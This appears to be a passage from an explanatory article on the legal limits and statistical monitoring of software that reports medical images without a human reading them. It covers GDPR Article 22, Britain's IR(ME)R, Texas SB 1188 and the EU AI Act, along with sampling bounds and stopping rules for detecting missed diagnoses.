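The separation between SCHUFA and the lender also weakens the analogy with hospitals. They were different organisations, and each could say the other was responsible. A hospital that runs software on its own patients' images is usually responsible for both the output and what follows from it, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The analogy is stronger if the supplier runs the software and adjusts the thresholds itself.

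Some decisions made by software may not have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. If the software assigns a mammogram to one reader instead of two, a radiologist still reads it, and a court might well consider the effect on the woman too small. Moving a suspected stroke case to the back of the queue could have a significant enough effect.

A programme that wants to leave exams unread would have to ask for explicit consent or obtain a specific legal basis. Consent is only free if women who refuse get a human reading. Van Kolfschooten similarly argues that the right to refuse a medical procedure is useless in practice if there is no alternative without AI. In breast screening, offering that alternative would add little work. At a typical PRAIM site, the software would clear about 13,600 exams a year. If 5% of these women asked for a radiologist, the site would have 680 extra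 exams to read. At 30 seconds each, that is less than six hours a year for each reader.

### Why British X-rays need a person

In Britain, a device certificate that allows reports no human has read doesn't permit a hospital to issue them for X-rays. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, which protect patients from unnecessary or badly managed radiation, prevent this. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, guidance for software developers in England, explains that only "appropriately qualified and trained human operators" can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure. The Care Quality Commission enforces the rule in England.

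A British hospital would break the law if it sent out ChestLink's reports unsigned, even though ChestLink has a European certificate for autonomous reporting. The certificate covers what a company may sell, but the hospital must still follow IR(ME)R, which governs what it does after exposing a patient to radiation.

The responsible person doesn't have to be a radiologist. Trained radiographers evaluate many X-rays in England, including those in the trial where immediate reporting led to earlier lung cancer diagnoses. A hospital that is short of radiologists can therefore train other staff to read X-rays, but it can't leave the whole job to a program.

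A hospital might instead ask one radiologist to take responsibility for a day's normal reports without opening the images. According to the NHS guidance, AI legally can't replace human decision making and should only support it, although the word "responsible" may seem to allow this arrangement. Signing unread reports in bulk would be a nominal review and hard to call a clinical evaluation.

IR(ME)R covers X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, but not photographs of the skin or retina. English hospitals can therefore let DERM discharge patients without a second read, although a missed melanoma may be as dangerous as a missed lung tumour. The difference makes sense only in terms of radiation, because a patient whose X-ray nobody evaluates has taken the risk of exposure for nothing. Accurate software would also give the patient the benefit of the exposure, so it would arguably serve the rule's purpose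 even though it doesn't meet the wording.

The NHS guidance mentions no plan to change the rule. A reform could let an employer authorise particular software for particular X-rays, with conditions such as a cap on the share that no person reviews. New device regulations alone wouldn't be enough, because IR(ME)R would still require a person for every exposure.

Similar questions may arise in the EU. IR(ME)R derives from European radiation law, and the current directive, 2013/59/Euratom, lists clinical evaluation of the outcome among a medical practitioner's responsibilities. Each country has written this into its own law. A screening programme that wants to use Vara's software for autonomous triage should therefore check its national radiation rules as well as the certificate.

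### A Texas rule about records

American states have begun to write their own rules. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records created with it to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell their patients that they use AI.

This sounds much like the British rule, but what must be reviewed is different. A Texas family doctor who uses retinal software could read its report, file it and tell the patient about the AI without looking at the photographs. That would probably satisfy the law unless the board's standards require more, but the use would still be autonomous. A doctor who reviews only the report may notice that it was filed under the wrong patient's name, but is unlikely to notice missed retinopathy.

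Federal law is stricter for mammograms. Every report must name the physician who interpreted the images, so an American clinic couldn't adopt Vara's autonomous triage under the current rules even if the FDA cleared the product for it.

The table applies the European and British rules to a program whose certificate and instructions allow it to report normal chest X-rays without a human reading them. The three columns show what a hospital might do with those reports.

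| Rule | Sends them out unread and monitors the site | Has a radiologist sign each one after two seconds | Has a radiologist read every X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, from August 2028 | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Article 26, from August 2028 | Probably met | Met only if someone also monitors the software | Met if someone also monitors the software |
| IR(ME)R, if the hospital is in Britain | Breached | Probably breached | Met |
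| Article 22 of the GDPR, if the hospital is in the EU | Needs consent or a specific law | Probably the same, since the signature adds nothing | Probably doesn't apply |

The first row does not vary because Article 14 applies to the product, which is the same in every arrangement. If the instructions required a radiologist to read every image, the first two arrangements would breach Article 26.

### Rereading a random sample

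A hospital that leaves some images unread can still oversee the software. It can have radiologists read a sample of the cleared images, track patient outcomes, and set limits at which it goes back to having every image read. These checks help satisfy Articles 14 and 26 but not IR(ME)R or Article 22, because reading one patient's X-ray doesn't give the next patient a human evaluation.

Rereading has to cover a surprisingly large number of images if misses are rare. Suppose the software wrongly clears a share *p* of images, and a radiologist rereads *n* cleared images chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean sample rules out that value with 95% confidence. The highest rate that remains possible therefore satisfies

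(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Rereads without a single miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Missed abnormalities still possible per 100,000 cleared images |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 750 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 23 |

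In six months, the software at the invented hospital with the workflow statement labels 8,000 X-rays clearly normal, and the hospital rereads 5% of them, or 400. If those 400 show no abnormalities, the miss rate could still be 0.75%, which would mean 57 missed abnormalities among the 7,600 X-rays that nobody read. The hospital would need almost four years to reach 3,000 rereads. By then the supplier would probably have updated the software, and results from the old version might be weak evidence about the new one.

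Breast screening is harder still. Radiologists in PRAIM's comparison group found cancer in about one in 4,300 of the exams tagged normal. To rule out any higher rate, a programme would have to reread about 13,000 exams, nearly all that the software would clear in a year at a typical site, and find no cancer. But if the true rate were one in 4,300, those exams would contain three cancers on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%.

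A sample with a miss still gives an upper bound on the miss rate, but a higher one. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one miss and about 6.3/*n* with two. A hospital that finds one miss in 3,000 rereads can rule out miss rates above 0.16%.

Sampling works much better where misses are common. In its trial, about 4% of IDx-DR's negative results were wrong. A sample of 400 negative results would contain around 17 misses, enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points.

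All these figures assume that whoever rereads an image notices every miss. If they notice only half, the bound doubles, and 3,000 clean rereads rule out only miss rates above 0.2%. Someone who knows that the software has already cleared every image in a pile may not look very hard. Mixing the sample unmarked into the ordinary worklist is therefore better, and would also help keep radiologists used to normal X-rays, which was Nash and colleagues' aim.

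A hospital can find more misses with the same effort by rereading the images that scored closest to the threshold. Suppose the 8,000 cleared X-rays contain 20 misses, and five of these are among the 400 with the highest scores. Rereading those 400 would find all five, whereas a random 400 would contain one on average. The five patients would benefit, but the hospital would still need a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate.

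### Later diagnoses and stopping limits

Following patients' later diagnoses can reveal misses that a second reader would also have overlooked. A screening programme can compare its list of cleared women with the cancer registry, and a hospital can check whether patients with a normal X-ray came back with pneumonia or a tumour. The method needs no extra readings, but it is slow, loses patients who move away, and can't always separate a missed cancer from one that grew after the test. Keeping the old images helps, since a radiologist can check whether the tumour was already visible.

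This protects patients only if the hospital acts on what it finds. It should decide in advance how many misses will make it return to full reading. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software normally misses an abnormality in one in every 400 X-rays it clears, so a half-year's sample of 400 contains one miss on average. The hospital wants to detect a rise to 1%.

| Misses in the sample that trigger full reading | Chance of stopping at the normal rate | Chance of stopping if the rate has risen to 1% |
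|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 98% |
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |

A limit of one miss would usually stop the software even when the miss rate had not changed. A limit of three would avoid most needless stops but fail to detect a fourfold rise in about a quarter of cases. Either way, the result comes late. By the end of the six months, a 1% miss rate would leave missed abnormalities in about 76 of the 7,600 unread X-rays. The hospital still has the images, so a sensible stopping rule would also require radiologists to read the unread ones.

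Faster warnings have to come from numbers that don't depend on finding misses. The same hospital takes about 770 adult chest X-rays a week, and its software normally labels 40% of them clearly normal. This share would typically vary by about two percentage points from week to week by chance. If a new X-ray machine pushed it to 50%, the hospital could notice within a week. It wouldn't know whether the additional X-rays were really normal, but radiologists could read every X-ray labeled clearly normal until it found out.
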